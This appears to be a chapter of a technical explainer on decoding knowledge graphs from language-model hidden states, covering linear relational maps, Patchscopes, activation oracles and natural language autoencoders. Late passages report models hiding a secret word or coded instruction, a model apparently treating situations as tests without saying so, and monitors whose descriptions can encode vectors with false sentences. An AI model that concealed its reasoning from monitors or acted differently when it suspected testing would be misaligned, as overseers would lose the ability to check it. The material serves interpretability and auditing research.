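A toy model with two numbers per hidden state shows both tests. Suppose F squares the first number and leaves the second alone, and the model answers "trumpet" if the first number of o is larger and "guitar" if the second is. The calculation uses two example musicians instead of eight, and β = 1:

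| | s | F(s) | Rows of J | F(s) − Js |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Musician B | (3, 2) | (9, 2) | (6, 0), (0, 1) | (−9, 0) |
| Average | | | W = (4, 0), (0, 1) | b = (−5, 0) |

Suppose s = (2, 1) for Miles Davis. The map gives (4 × 2 − 5, 1) = (3, 1), while the model computes (4, 1). The outputs differ, but both mean "trumpet", so the map is faithful for this subject.

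Suppose the hidden state for Cat Stevens is s′ = (1, 4), from which the model computes o′ = (1, 4) and predicts "guitar". To match this, the output for Miles Davis has to change by (1, 4) − (4, 1) = (−3, 3). Undoing W divides the first number by 4, which gives Δs = (−0.75, 3). The edited state for Miles Davis is then (1.25, 4). Because the linear map is only approximate, the model computes about (1.56, 4) from this state instead of (1, 4), but it still predicts "guitar".

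### Results on 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, mainly on GPT-J. Besides facts about famous entities, the relations covered common sense, grammar and stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for 48 per cent of the relations, but the range was enormous:

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
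|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative form | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The methods did nearly as badly on people's parents. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't linearly encode so many possible names at a single layer and uses some more complicated procedure instead. The same pattern appears in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted LREs to it and got 87.5 per cent faithfulness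 for capitals and 7.5 per cent for fathers.

Some of the high scores are less impressive because the relations have few possible objects. Of the 22 relations that scored above 60 per cent in GPT-J, 12 have ten or fewer different objects. The maps still consistently beat random guessing.

Scoring only the first token of the object can also count a map as faithful when it hasn't identified the object. The 69 universities in the data begin with only 37 different tokens. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that returns "University" for them counts as faithful. They also initially measured perfect faithfulness for the birth years and election years of US presidents, because the model and the map were both producing a space as the first token. When they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness was 74 per cent for birth years and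 79 per cent for election years.

The choice of test facts also matters for an audit. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model completed correctly, so their scores don't show how well a map reproduces a false belief. Rohweder and colleagues compared each map with the model's answers, right or wrong, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, averaging 81 per cent compared with 59 per cent. Even an approximate map can evidently provide a useful direction for editing a hidden state. The successful edits are good evidence that the model uses those directions, but they don't mean the map's own answers are reliable. For company headquarters, edits worked about half the time, while the map agreed with the model for only about one company in five.

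### The attribute lens

A fitted map can also be applied to hidden states other than the one it was fitted on. Hernandez and colleagues applied maps to the hidden states at every layer and token of a prompt, and called this the attribute lens. They gave GPT-J the words "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley, a former US senator, had played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. The map for sports decoded basketball from the hidden states and the map for universities decoded Princeton, although the prompt asked about neither.

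The lens can also recover an attribute that the model does not output, as it did when it ranked London first for England in many of the prompts that had repeated the falsehood about Oslo. In a second version of that experiment, the prompt stated the falsehood once, followed by an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 3 per cent of these prompts. The lens ranked it first in 63 per cent and in the top three in 78 per cent.

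An auditor could use this to detect when a model's output contradicts what its hidden states encode about a subject. The experiment is an easy case, though, because GPT-J completes all of these facts correctly without the distraction. It doesn't show that the lens would work on a model that encodes a fact but doesn't output it under any prompt.

### From maps to a graph

A set of LREs could fill in a graph as follows:

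1. Choose the relations, and fit W and b for each from eight examples.
2. Run the model on the name of each subject and save the hidden state of its last token.
3. Apply every map that suits the subject's type, and write down the top token as the object.

Building the graph this way would leave gaps, but it would take little compute because one run of the model per subject is enough for all relations that use the same layer. The prompt can be just the subject's name, because Hernandez and colleagues got similar faithfulness from hidden states computed without any surrounding text.

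Someone has to choose the relations beforehand, which brings back the availability bias of a fixed schema. Relations without a good linear map, such as a company's CEO or a person's parents, would be missing from the graph or mostly wrong. Many objects would be fragments, because the map gives only their first token.

Rare facts are probably harder too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations appeared together in training text. A relation's average count correlated at 0.82 with the causality of its LRE. Causality was consistently above 90 per cent once the average passed about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held regardless of when in training the model reached that number.

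These averages describe whole relations, but a small result from Rohweder and colleagues suggests a similar pattern for individual subjects. OLMo-3-7B correctly answered questions about the capitals of 22 countries. The LRE reproduced seven of the nine capitals for countries in the original dataset, but only five of the 13 for added countries, which appear less often in text.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression that uses the quality of an LRE to estimate how often a name occurred in the training data. Its estimates were approximate but useful, even for a model with a different training set. An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data could use such a method to get a rough idea of what the model was trained on.

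### False edges

For those 22 countries, the maps returned wrong answers, such as "Paris" for Morocco and Ivory Coast, "Geneva" for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan. The model itself had answered correctly in every case, so these would be false edges introduced by the map.

Names cause another kind of error. For the actor Barry Sobel, a related readout ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five words. Rohweder and colleagues think these words fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. The last tokens of a name seem to largely determine which entity the hidden state represents, so a decoded edge can be true of a different person whose name ends the same way.

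A more basic problem is that a linear map gives an output for every vector, and none of those outputs means "don't know". A map from musicians to their instruments will therefore return an instrument for a musician the model has never encountered, or for the city of Alton.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. The models should have declined to answer, but when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, one answered "United States". The models invented answers more often for relations that a linear map fitted better, with correlations ranging from 0.58 to 0.84.

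Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce a plausible object for any subject, even an unknown one. Their evidence is correlational, and they fitted the maps on real subjects without applying them to the invented ones. Plausible answers are also easier to guess for some relations than for others, and their controls only partly rule this out as the cause of the correlation. If the pattern holds, models would make up answers most readily for the relations that linear maps capture best, which is a problem for graphs decoded with those maps.

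An auditor could check for this by applying the maps to invented names. If the maps give "United States" as high a probability for "Tedoso Hall" as for a real American landmark, the auditor can't use that probability to distinguish facts the model has learned from guesses.

### Relations or coarser properties

A false edge can also have the right object but the wrong label. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured only its own relation should fail on the others.

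Many maps also worked on relations they weren't fitted to. Those for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were almost interchangeable, each scoring around 65 per cent on the others' subjects. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the map fitted to characteristics. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit were also interchangeable, but scored only about 30 per cent. Maps with a country as their object formed another such group. Some overlaps were superficial. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because words such as "bright" and "brightest" tend to start with the same token.

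Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country" or "gender", rather than specific relations. They trained and scored their maps using true answers, so the experiment measures accuracy, not agreement with the model. It also used a set of 79 relations deliberately built to overlap. In the original 47, most maps worked best on their own relation.

A coarse map does little harm to a graph as long as the subject's type determines the relation. A landmark's country, for example, is presumably the one it stands in. But for a person, a "country" map could return the country of birth, citizenship or residence, and the graph would label all of them with whichever relation the builder had in mind.

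Capitals and largest cities allow a direct test of this, because both relations link a country to a city. Rohweder and colleagues used 22 countries where the capital is not the largest city, and the LRE for each relation was correct for 12 of them. For the nine countries from the original dataset, each LRE was correct for seven, so both must have been correct for at least five, returning a different city for each relation. The LREs can therefore separate two closely related relations, at least for some well-known subjects.

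Rohweder and colleagues then swapped parts of the maps. Combining the offset for capitals with the matrix for largest cities still gave the capital for 12 countries. The reverse combination gave the largest city for eight. The offset alone never gave the right answer. The offset seems mainly to determine which relation the map computes, while the matrix adds information about the subject and is partly interchangeable. This may explain some of the overlap that Christ and colleagues found, although they swapped whole maps. Fathers and mothers would have been a stronger test, but the LREs for those relations almost never gave the right name.

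### Why some relations decode better

Rohweder and colleagues also asked whether one could predict an LRE's faithfulness without using the relation. Their tool, the entity lens, starts from a neutral prompt such as "Miles Davis is known for". They average the Jacobians for other entities of the same type and apply the result to the subject's hidden state, which gives a ranking of words the model tends to produce about that subject. They then check how high the model's answer to the relation's question, such as "trumpet", appears in this ranking.

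Over 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.74. A relation seems easy to decode when its object is prominent in the subject's hidden state. For example, people are often known for their sport or instrument, but seldom for their father. The number of possible objects also matters. Few names are "known for" their gender, but a linear map can still decode it well when there are only two options.

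The result is weaker in other models. In six of them the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in two of those, GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, reading the subject's hidden state as words predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did. The lens also works poorly for single facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between its ranking and the LRE's was 0.24. The lens can therefore help an auditor choose relations for a graph, but not decide which edges to trust.

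If prominence is the explanation, a graph built from LREs will over-represent what each subject is famous for. A missing edge between a company and its CEO would then be weak evidence that the model hasn't learned who runs the company.

### Turning the map around

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used the inverted map to classify subjects. They computed a direction in the hidden states for each pair of relation and object, such as "located in France", and called it a linear relational concept. For this example, they took the hidden states the model produces for "France", subtracted the offset b, applied the inverse of W, averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1. To find a city's country, you take the dot product of the city's hidden state with each country's direction and choose the country with the largest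 result.

This avoids the first-token problem, in which an ordinary LRE can't tell "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton" because both begin with "Bill". The map no longer has to reproduce the model's next token, so Chanin and colleagues could average an object's hidden states over all its tokens and take them from an earlier layer.

On the relations from the 2023 dataset, the method chose the right object 81 per cent of the time in Llama 2, compared with 73 per cent for a support vector machine, a standard kind of trained classifier. Edits with the method's directions changed the model's answers 78 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the support vector machine. In GPT-J, the method's advantage was statistically significant for editing but not for accuracy.

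The method needs at least one example for every object, so it can only choose from a fixed list of objects. It can't be tested on a relation such as capitals, where each object belongs to a single subject. It also assumes that a model has stored a fact if it gives the right answer. Chanin and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, because GPT-J correctly completes "Sam Eastwood's father is named" with "Clint Eastwood" but gives the same father to almost any made-up person with the surname Eastwood.

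### Probes that learn the answer themselves

The support vector machine in that comparison is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from hidden states. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe with few training examples can usually find some combination that fits those examples. The probe may then have learned the answers itself instead of extracting them from the language model. This is less of a concern for LREs.

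A control task, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, measures how well a probe can memorise answers. It keeps the hidden states but assigns the answers at random, so that Miles Davis might be paired with the violin, and then trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe also does well on the random answers, it has the capacity to memorise, and its score on the real facts is weak evidence that the hidden states encode the relation. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

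Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. They trained a linear probe on a sentence's hidden states to match the model's answers to questions about that sentence, such as which of 20 languages it is in. On Llama 3.1, the probe's agreement with the model was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but it was 0.05 when they shuffled the hidden states among the sentences before training. The probe also agreed well with the model (0.88) on whether sentences were subjective, although Llama's answers to that question were no better than always choosing the most common one. The probe was therefore reproducing the model's answers rather than the correct ones, as an audit requires.

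In the same experiments, LREs nearly matched the trained probe only at detecting whether a statement is true. Valer and colleagues conclude that LREs miss some linear structure. They studied properties of sentences, so their result doesn't establish that a better probe would recover relations such as a company's CEO or a person's parents. Ravfogel and colleagues did probe for facts about entities, fitting linear maps to five language models with far more examples per relation than an LRE uses. These maps worked best for people and worst for films.

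Ravfogel and colleagues tested their probes on subjects that were not in the training set, so the probes could not succeed by memorising answers. But a probe could still learn that Italian-looking names go with the Italian language, and then give the right native language for a singer the model has learned nothing about. Testing with invented Italian names would expose this, but new subjects or random answers would not, because the link between names and languages is real.

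A probe can also predict the relation instead of the object, which might reduce the need to choose a map beforehand. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* describes probes that read the outputs of individual attention heads just before the model writes the object. The best probe picked the right relation 91 per cent of the time when given five relations to choose from and five examples of each. The paper also traces each decision to particular heads and words, but warns that this explains the probe's decision and not the model's computation.

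LREs mostly avoid the risk of memorising because their matrix comes from the model's own derivatives. With eight examples, they were also more faithful than a regression trained on the same number. They still involve some fitting, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of the inverse that gave each relation the best causality. Rohweder and colleagues also chose settings on the subjects they scored, and they describe their faithfulness figures as in-sample estimates. An auditor should choose these settings on one group of subjects and report the scores on another.

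## Making the model put its hidden states into words

A linear relational embedding returns one token for one relation chosen beforehand. Another approach is to have a language model describe a hidden state in whole sentences. This can produce triples with relations nobody specified, but makes it harder to tell where each triple comes from.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use activation patching to read a hidden state instead of locating a fact. To test whether the hidden state for "United States" gives access to the country's largest city, they do the following:

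1. Run the model on a text that mentions the United States, and save the hidden state of "States" after one layer.
2. Start a second run on the prompt "The largest city in x", where x is a placeholder.
3. At a chosen layer of this run, replace the hidden state of x with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens.

The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. A prompt that calls for a short description can show how a model assembles the meaning of a name. The team took the hidden state of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The second run described a country in the United Kingdom when given the states from layers 1 and 2, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself, with the years of her birth and death, for layer 6.

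They also compared the method with trained linear probes on 12 relations in GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. It named a company's CEO correctly in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for the probe. But the scoring favoured Patchscopes. The team inserted each hidden state at every layer of the second run in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer, while the probe produced only one answer.

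The linear map that Hernandez and colleagues fitted also did badly on this relation, so perhaps the hidden state contains the CEO's name in a form that linear methods can't read. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden state may identify only the company, in which case the second run retrieves the CEO's name. The layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct answer doesn't show that the hidden state contained the whole answer. The method guarantees only that nothing else from the original text gets into the second run.

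### One graph for every layer

Bronzini and colleagues used this technique to build knowledge graphs from Llama 2, in its chat version with 7 billion parameters. For a claim such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", the method works as follows:

1. **Check the claim.** A prompt instructs the model to act as a fact-checker, label the claim true or false, and list the facts behind the verdict. The program saves the hidden states of the claim's tokens after every layer.
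2. **Summarise one layer.** The program adds up the hidden states of the claim's nouns and verbs, using only the last token of each. All other tokens get a weight of zero.
3. **Start a decoding run.** A second prompt contains three solved examples, about Berlin, *Hamlet* and the Beatles, followed by the placeholder x where the next claim would go. The program replaces the input vector of x with the summary.
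4. **Collect predicates.** The model writes a label and a list of facts in logical notation, such as IsPlay(Hamlet) and AuthorOf(Hamlet, William Shakespeare).
5. **Convert them to triples.** These two predicates become (Hamlet, is, play) and (Hamlet, authorOf, William Shakespeare). A negated predicate becomes a triple with a negated relation.
6. **Repeat for every layer.** The result is a series of graphs, one per layer.

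In preliminary trials, prompting for plain triples gave more isolated facts, mostly about the claim's subject. With the logical notation, the model was more likely to connect and contrast facts, for example by adding that Edgar Allan Poe did not write *Hamlet*.

The team ran the method on 1,000 general claims from the FEVER dataset and 400 claims about climate change from CLIMATE-FEVER. The third row of the table follows from the share of true claims in each sample.

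| | FEVER | CLIMATE-FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct verdicts | 58.1% | 71.0% |
| Correct verdicts if the answer were always "true" | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Layers that agree with a "true" verdict | 54% | 49% |
| Layers that agree with a "false" verdict | 14% | 10% |

Llama 2 was a poor fact-checker. On FEVER, it rejected 91 per cent of the false claims but accepted only 46 per cent of the true ones. An auditor could still use the graphs to look for the causes of its mistakes, but only if the graphs reflect how the model reached its verdicts.

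The last two rows of the table cast doubt on that. They compare the verdict with the labels from the decoding runs, and when the verdict was "false", very few layers gave the same label. One likely reason is that the summary is a sum, which has no word order. For "Edgar Allan Poe wrote *Hamlet*", it mixes the hidden states of "Poe", "wrote" and "Hamlet", and the decoding run may list true facts about the poet and the play. For the claim that the Joker murdered Robin in a 1989 book, the graph from layer 17 shows Batman and the Joker killing each other and omits Robin.

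### From early to late layers

The graphs changed in a fairly regular way from layer to layer. The right-hand column of this table follows the claim "Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child":

| Layers | Typical output | Output for Empress Matilda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Fragments of words and guesses at names; usable in about 40% of runs | An apology that "Mildilda" is not a valid name (layer 2) |
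| 4 | Facts about related things; usable in about 75% | Mary Queen of Scots was a queen from Scotland |
| 5 to 21 | Facts about the subject, then facts closer to the claim | Matilda was born in England (layer 7) and moved to Germany (layer 16) |
| 27 to 32 | Mostly unstructured text; over 90% unusable | A request for clarification |

Some graphs also seemed to show where the model went wrong. For Charlemagne, the layer 9 graph contained facts about the right emperor, but the layer 14 graph replaced him with Charles V, who ruled seven centuries later. For the claim that George Lucas founded a visual effects company, the layer 9 graph listed him as the founder of Industrial Light & Magic but showed its abbreviation, ILM, as a separate entity. By layer 19, the graph linked Lucas only to the full name and labeled only "ILM" as a special effects company. The model's answer then failed to connect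 Lucas with the company. If the graphs are faithful, an auditor could trace this error to the model treating one company as two.

The decline in the last layers is harder to interpret. Bronzini and colleagues speculate that these hidden states contain few facts and that the model's attention therefore shifts to the examples in the prompt. But the facts may still be there in a form that the decoding run can't use. The method inserts every summary at the model's input, in place of an ordinary word vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that hidden states in later layers increasingly serve to predict the next token, which would make them unlike input vectors.

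### Where a decoded triple comes from

Treating a decoded triple as a fact in the hidden state assumes that the decoding run only puts that state into words. A triple can get into the graph in at least three other ways.

The triple (Empress Matilda, movedTo, Germany) at layer 16 may repeat the claim rather than recall a fact. The model had just read those words, and their hidden states went into the summary, so it could reassemble the triple without knowing anything about Matilda.

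A decoded triple may also come from the decoding prompt. At layer 20, the graph for the claim about Robin and the Joker contains triples describing the Beatles as a rock band from Liverpool, which copy the last example in the prompt almost word for word. These triples are correctly formed and true, so neither a format check nor a comparison with Wikidata would remove them.

Finally, the decoding run may recall the fact itself instead of reading it from the summary. A summary that contains little more than the name "Christmas Day" could be enough for Llama 2 to write that it falls on 25 December. Both runs use the same weights, so such a triple is still evidence of what Llama 2 has learned, just as it would be if the model had been prompted with the name. But it doesn't show that the fact was present at that layer, or any other, while the model checked the claim.

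The decoded graph also depends on which tokens are included in the summary. With the usual summary, the layer 11 graph for a claim about the creator of the television series *BoJack Horseman* correctly showed Raphael Bob-Waksberg. When the team included every token of the claim, the graph for the same layer showed the writer Bryan Fuller and his series *Hannibal*, even though the hidden states were the same. Bronzini and colleagues point out that they had no ground truth for the decoded facts and could only judge their relevance by eye.

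Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured how far decoders rely on their own knowledge. They used six relations, such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport, and two kinds of decoder. One was an ordinary Patchscope. The other was a model trained on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about hidden states. As a baseline, they gave an untrained copy of the model the original text and the question, with no hidden states. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

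| Input to the decoder | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, untrained decoder (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Hidden states, decoder trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Original text only, untrained model | 64% | 68% |

The decoders did no better than a model that never saw the hidden states. A good score on such a test therefore can't show that the hidden states contain the facts, although they may. In a related experiment, the team trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states at layer 15, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 82 per cent on currencies and 76 per cent on athletes' sports, compared with 79 and 84 per cent for the trained decoder. A decoder could therefore do well by recovering the words and answering from its own knowledge.

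To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues trained the target (the model whose hidden states they were decoding) on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and so on, so that it learned facts the decoder had not. Neither kind of decoder got a single answer right. That test was harsh, because the decoder had to produce made-up words it had never seen. But when the team shuffled real foods and sports among the people instead, the trained decoder still scored only 0 to 8 per cent. Its answers fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names better than the facts the target had learned.

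They also tried the opposite, pairing a decoder that had learned about invented people with a target that had not. The decoder should have found nothing, yet it answered correctly in 12 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the attribute and method. Its training data had at most ten options per attribute, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but the invented words could only have come from the decoder.

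This is a serious problem for an audit of false beliefs. If a model places Alton in Missouri but the decoder has learned that it is in Illinois, the decoder may write "Illinois" and hide the error.

### Controls for a decoding run

A few extra runs can help to establish where a triple comes from:

| Change | What the result would mean |
|---|---|
| Replace the hidden state with the entity's name as ordinary text | If the triple still appears, the name alone is enough to produce it |
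| Insert a hidden state from an unrelated claim | If the triple remains, it comes from the prompt |
| Use different examples in the prompt | If the Beatles disappear from the graph, they came from the examples |
| Insert the hidden state of an invented name | Any specific fact is a guess |
| Change a fact in the target but not in the decoder | If the changed fact appears, it came from the hidden state |

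Some experiments already replace the hidden state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a fixed list of candidate concepts and swaps the source state to see whether their ranking changes. The control task for probes described earlier serves a similar purpose, but it uses random answers, so it would not reveal that a decoder is recalling true facts.

Changing a fact in only one model gives the strongest evidence. An experimenter could use ROME to edit the target model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, then decode its hidden states with an unedited copy. If the copy writes "Paris", it must have got this from the hidden state, since its own weights still place the Space Needle in Seattle. If it writes "Seattle", the result is ambiguous, because the decoder may have overridden information in the hidden state. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test that needs no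 editing. It uses questions that the two models answer differently and checks whether the target's hidden states change the decoder's answer.

### Decoders trained to answer questions

A Patchscope relies on an ordinary model to interpret a vector in an unusual place. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which instead trains a model, called the decoder, for the task. The training examples come from conversations in which an assistant follows hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The decoder receives hidden states from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to answer correctly.

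Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, for instance about whether a statement is true, and a task in which the decoder predicts the words before or after the ones whose hidden states it receives. They call the result an activation oracle. Instead of replacing the placeholder's hidden state h, they add the target's hidden state v to it, rescaled to the same length:

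new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle starts as a copy of the target, and training uses only the target's original version. The team then tested it on versions with extra training, whose new knowledge the oracle could not have learned:

| Information to recover | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that Gemma 2 gives hints about but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method using hidden states |
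| A coded instruction that Llama 3.3 follows but does not reveal | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method using hidden states |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained decoder |
| Facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | No clear gain from the extra training tasks |

The tests in the last two rows come closest to extracting a graph. The target processes only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle is asked about her favourite food. The name, the relation "favourite food" and the oracle's answer form a triple. The team had shuffled the attributes, so a person's name gave no clue to the answer. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the oracle reads some facts from the hidden states, which the decoders in Li and colleagues mostly failed to do.

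A graph made this way would still be mostly wrong. If the oracle answered all 600 questions, covering six attributes for each of 100 people, at 14 per cent accuracy, the graph would contain about 84 correct edges and 516 false ones, with no indication of which were correct. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guesses because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

The low scores may be partly due to the target. The models with extra training answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Elhelo and colleagues found a similar dependence on format. This suggests that the hidden states did not contain some facts in a generally usable form.

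*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a remedy of drawing several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. This should remove unstable guesses, but not facts the decoder consistently supplies from its own weights.

Oracles can also fail to report a concept that the hidden state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can cause this failure for particular concepts. A missing edge in a decoded graph is therefore as ambiguous as one in a crawled graph.

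Newer oracles read more of the target model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes hidden states from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B and inserts them into the corresponding layers of the oracle. Three quarters of the training examples concern the user or the surrounding text, and the rest involve predicting the model's response or its next reasoning step. None of these tasks specifically targets stored facts about entities, so better results at monitoring conversations would not necessarily lead to better knowledge graphs.

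### Descriptions judged by reconstruction

Training an oracle takes questions with known answers, but nobody has a list of what a hidden state contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two models. One describes a hidden state in English, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the reconstruction is scored because the description can't be checked directly.

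Reconstruction quality is usually measured as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the hidden states)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, while always guessing the average hidden state gives 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports values of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models and stresses that the measure compares vectors, not claims. The two models could in principle use a false sentence as a code for a particular vector.

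*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that accurately reconstructing a hidden state from a description is no evidence that the description is true. Before the main training, the describing model learns from another model's guesses about what a hidden state might mean. For Qwen2.5-7B, the experimenters replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. After training, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as with plausible guesses, but 99.3 per cent of the statements in the descriptions were implausible. The experimenters were deliberately trying to mislead the method, so this figure isn't an error rate for normal use.

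Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that invented content also increases during ordinary training, as the models learn to reconstruct a single vector. The usual reward gives two descriptions the same score if the hidden states they allow have the same average, even if the ranges differ. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of hidden states compatible with a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, it kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of invented content.

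The decoder's own knowledge can enter these descriptions too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the describing model's processing instead of the monitored model's. It also argues that monitoring hidden states can only outperform reading the transcript when the hidden states contain information missing from the input, such as a secret learned in training.

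Despite these problems, the descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They revealed cases where the model appeared to treat a situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated these findings with independent methods.

Interest in such tools is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Some invented content is acceptable in a monitor's output if people investigate its warnings before acting on them. An auditor would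 need to check each edge of a decoded graph in a similar way before reporting it as something the model has learned.

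## Graphs whose nodes are learned features

When a decoder puts a hidden state into words, the decoder's own knowledge can end up in the graph. An alternative is to split the hidden state into parts, find what each part responds to, and draw edges between them. The nodes then come from the model's own activity, though someone still has to name them and decide what counts as an edge.

### From neurons to features

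Superposition makes most neurons poor nodes, although they are the obvious parts to use. If an edge started at a neuron that responds to many unrelated things, nobody could tell which of them the edge was about.

To see how this mixture arises, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, but the model must represent three concepts: jazz, Illinois and capital cities. It can give each concept a direction, such as (1, 0) for jazz, (−0.6, 0.8) for Illinois and (−0.6, −0.8) for capitals. Each direction would make a better node than the first number, which changes with all three concepts.

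A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions when nobody knows them in advance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two steps, where h is the hidden state:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first step computes an activation for every feature, and the function σ sets negative values to zero. The second step rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W₂, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss:

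loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × (sum of the activations)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many active features, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, such as 64.

In the toy example, an SAE that had found the three directions and used them in both steps would behave as follows:

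| Concepts present | Hidden state | Activations for jazz, Illinois, capitals | Rebuilt hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz, strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Illinois, strength 3 | (−1.8, 2.4) | 0, 3, 0 | (−1.8, 2.4) |
| Both | (0.2, 2.4) | 0.2, 1.8, 0 | (−0.88, 1.44) |

The method recovers each concept perfectly when it appears alone. When both are present, their directions interfere, jazz almost disappears, and the squared error is about 2.1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so their directions interfere less, but the method still relies on few concepts being active at once.

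An SAE describes what a hidden state contains but not how the model computed it. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, a transcoder instead learns to imitate a feed-forward layer. It has the same two steps as an SAE, but it is trained to produce the layer's output from the layer's input. Each feature therefore detects one pattern in the input and adds another to the output, so researchers can calculate how one feature affects a later one.

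### Concepts, not entities

A feature is a pattern that the model responds to, and its label is someone's summary of that pattern. A feature need not correspond to any entity. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They found no single node for Jordan, so they grouped several features by hand. Some responded to "Michael", one to the full name, and others to different celebrities. One of the grouped features responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

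An edge between features starts out as a number whose meaning depends on how it was calculated, so it is not yet a relation either.

### Edges from co-occurrence

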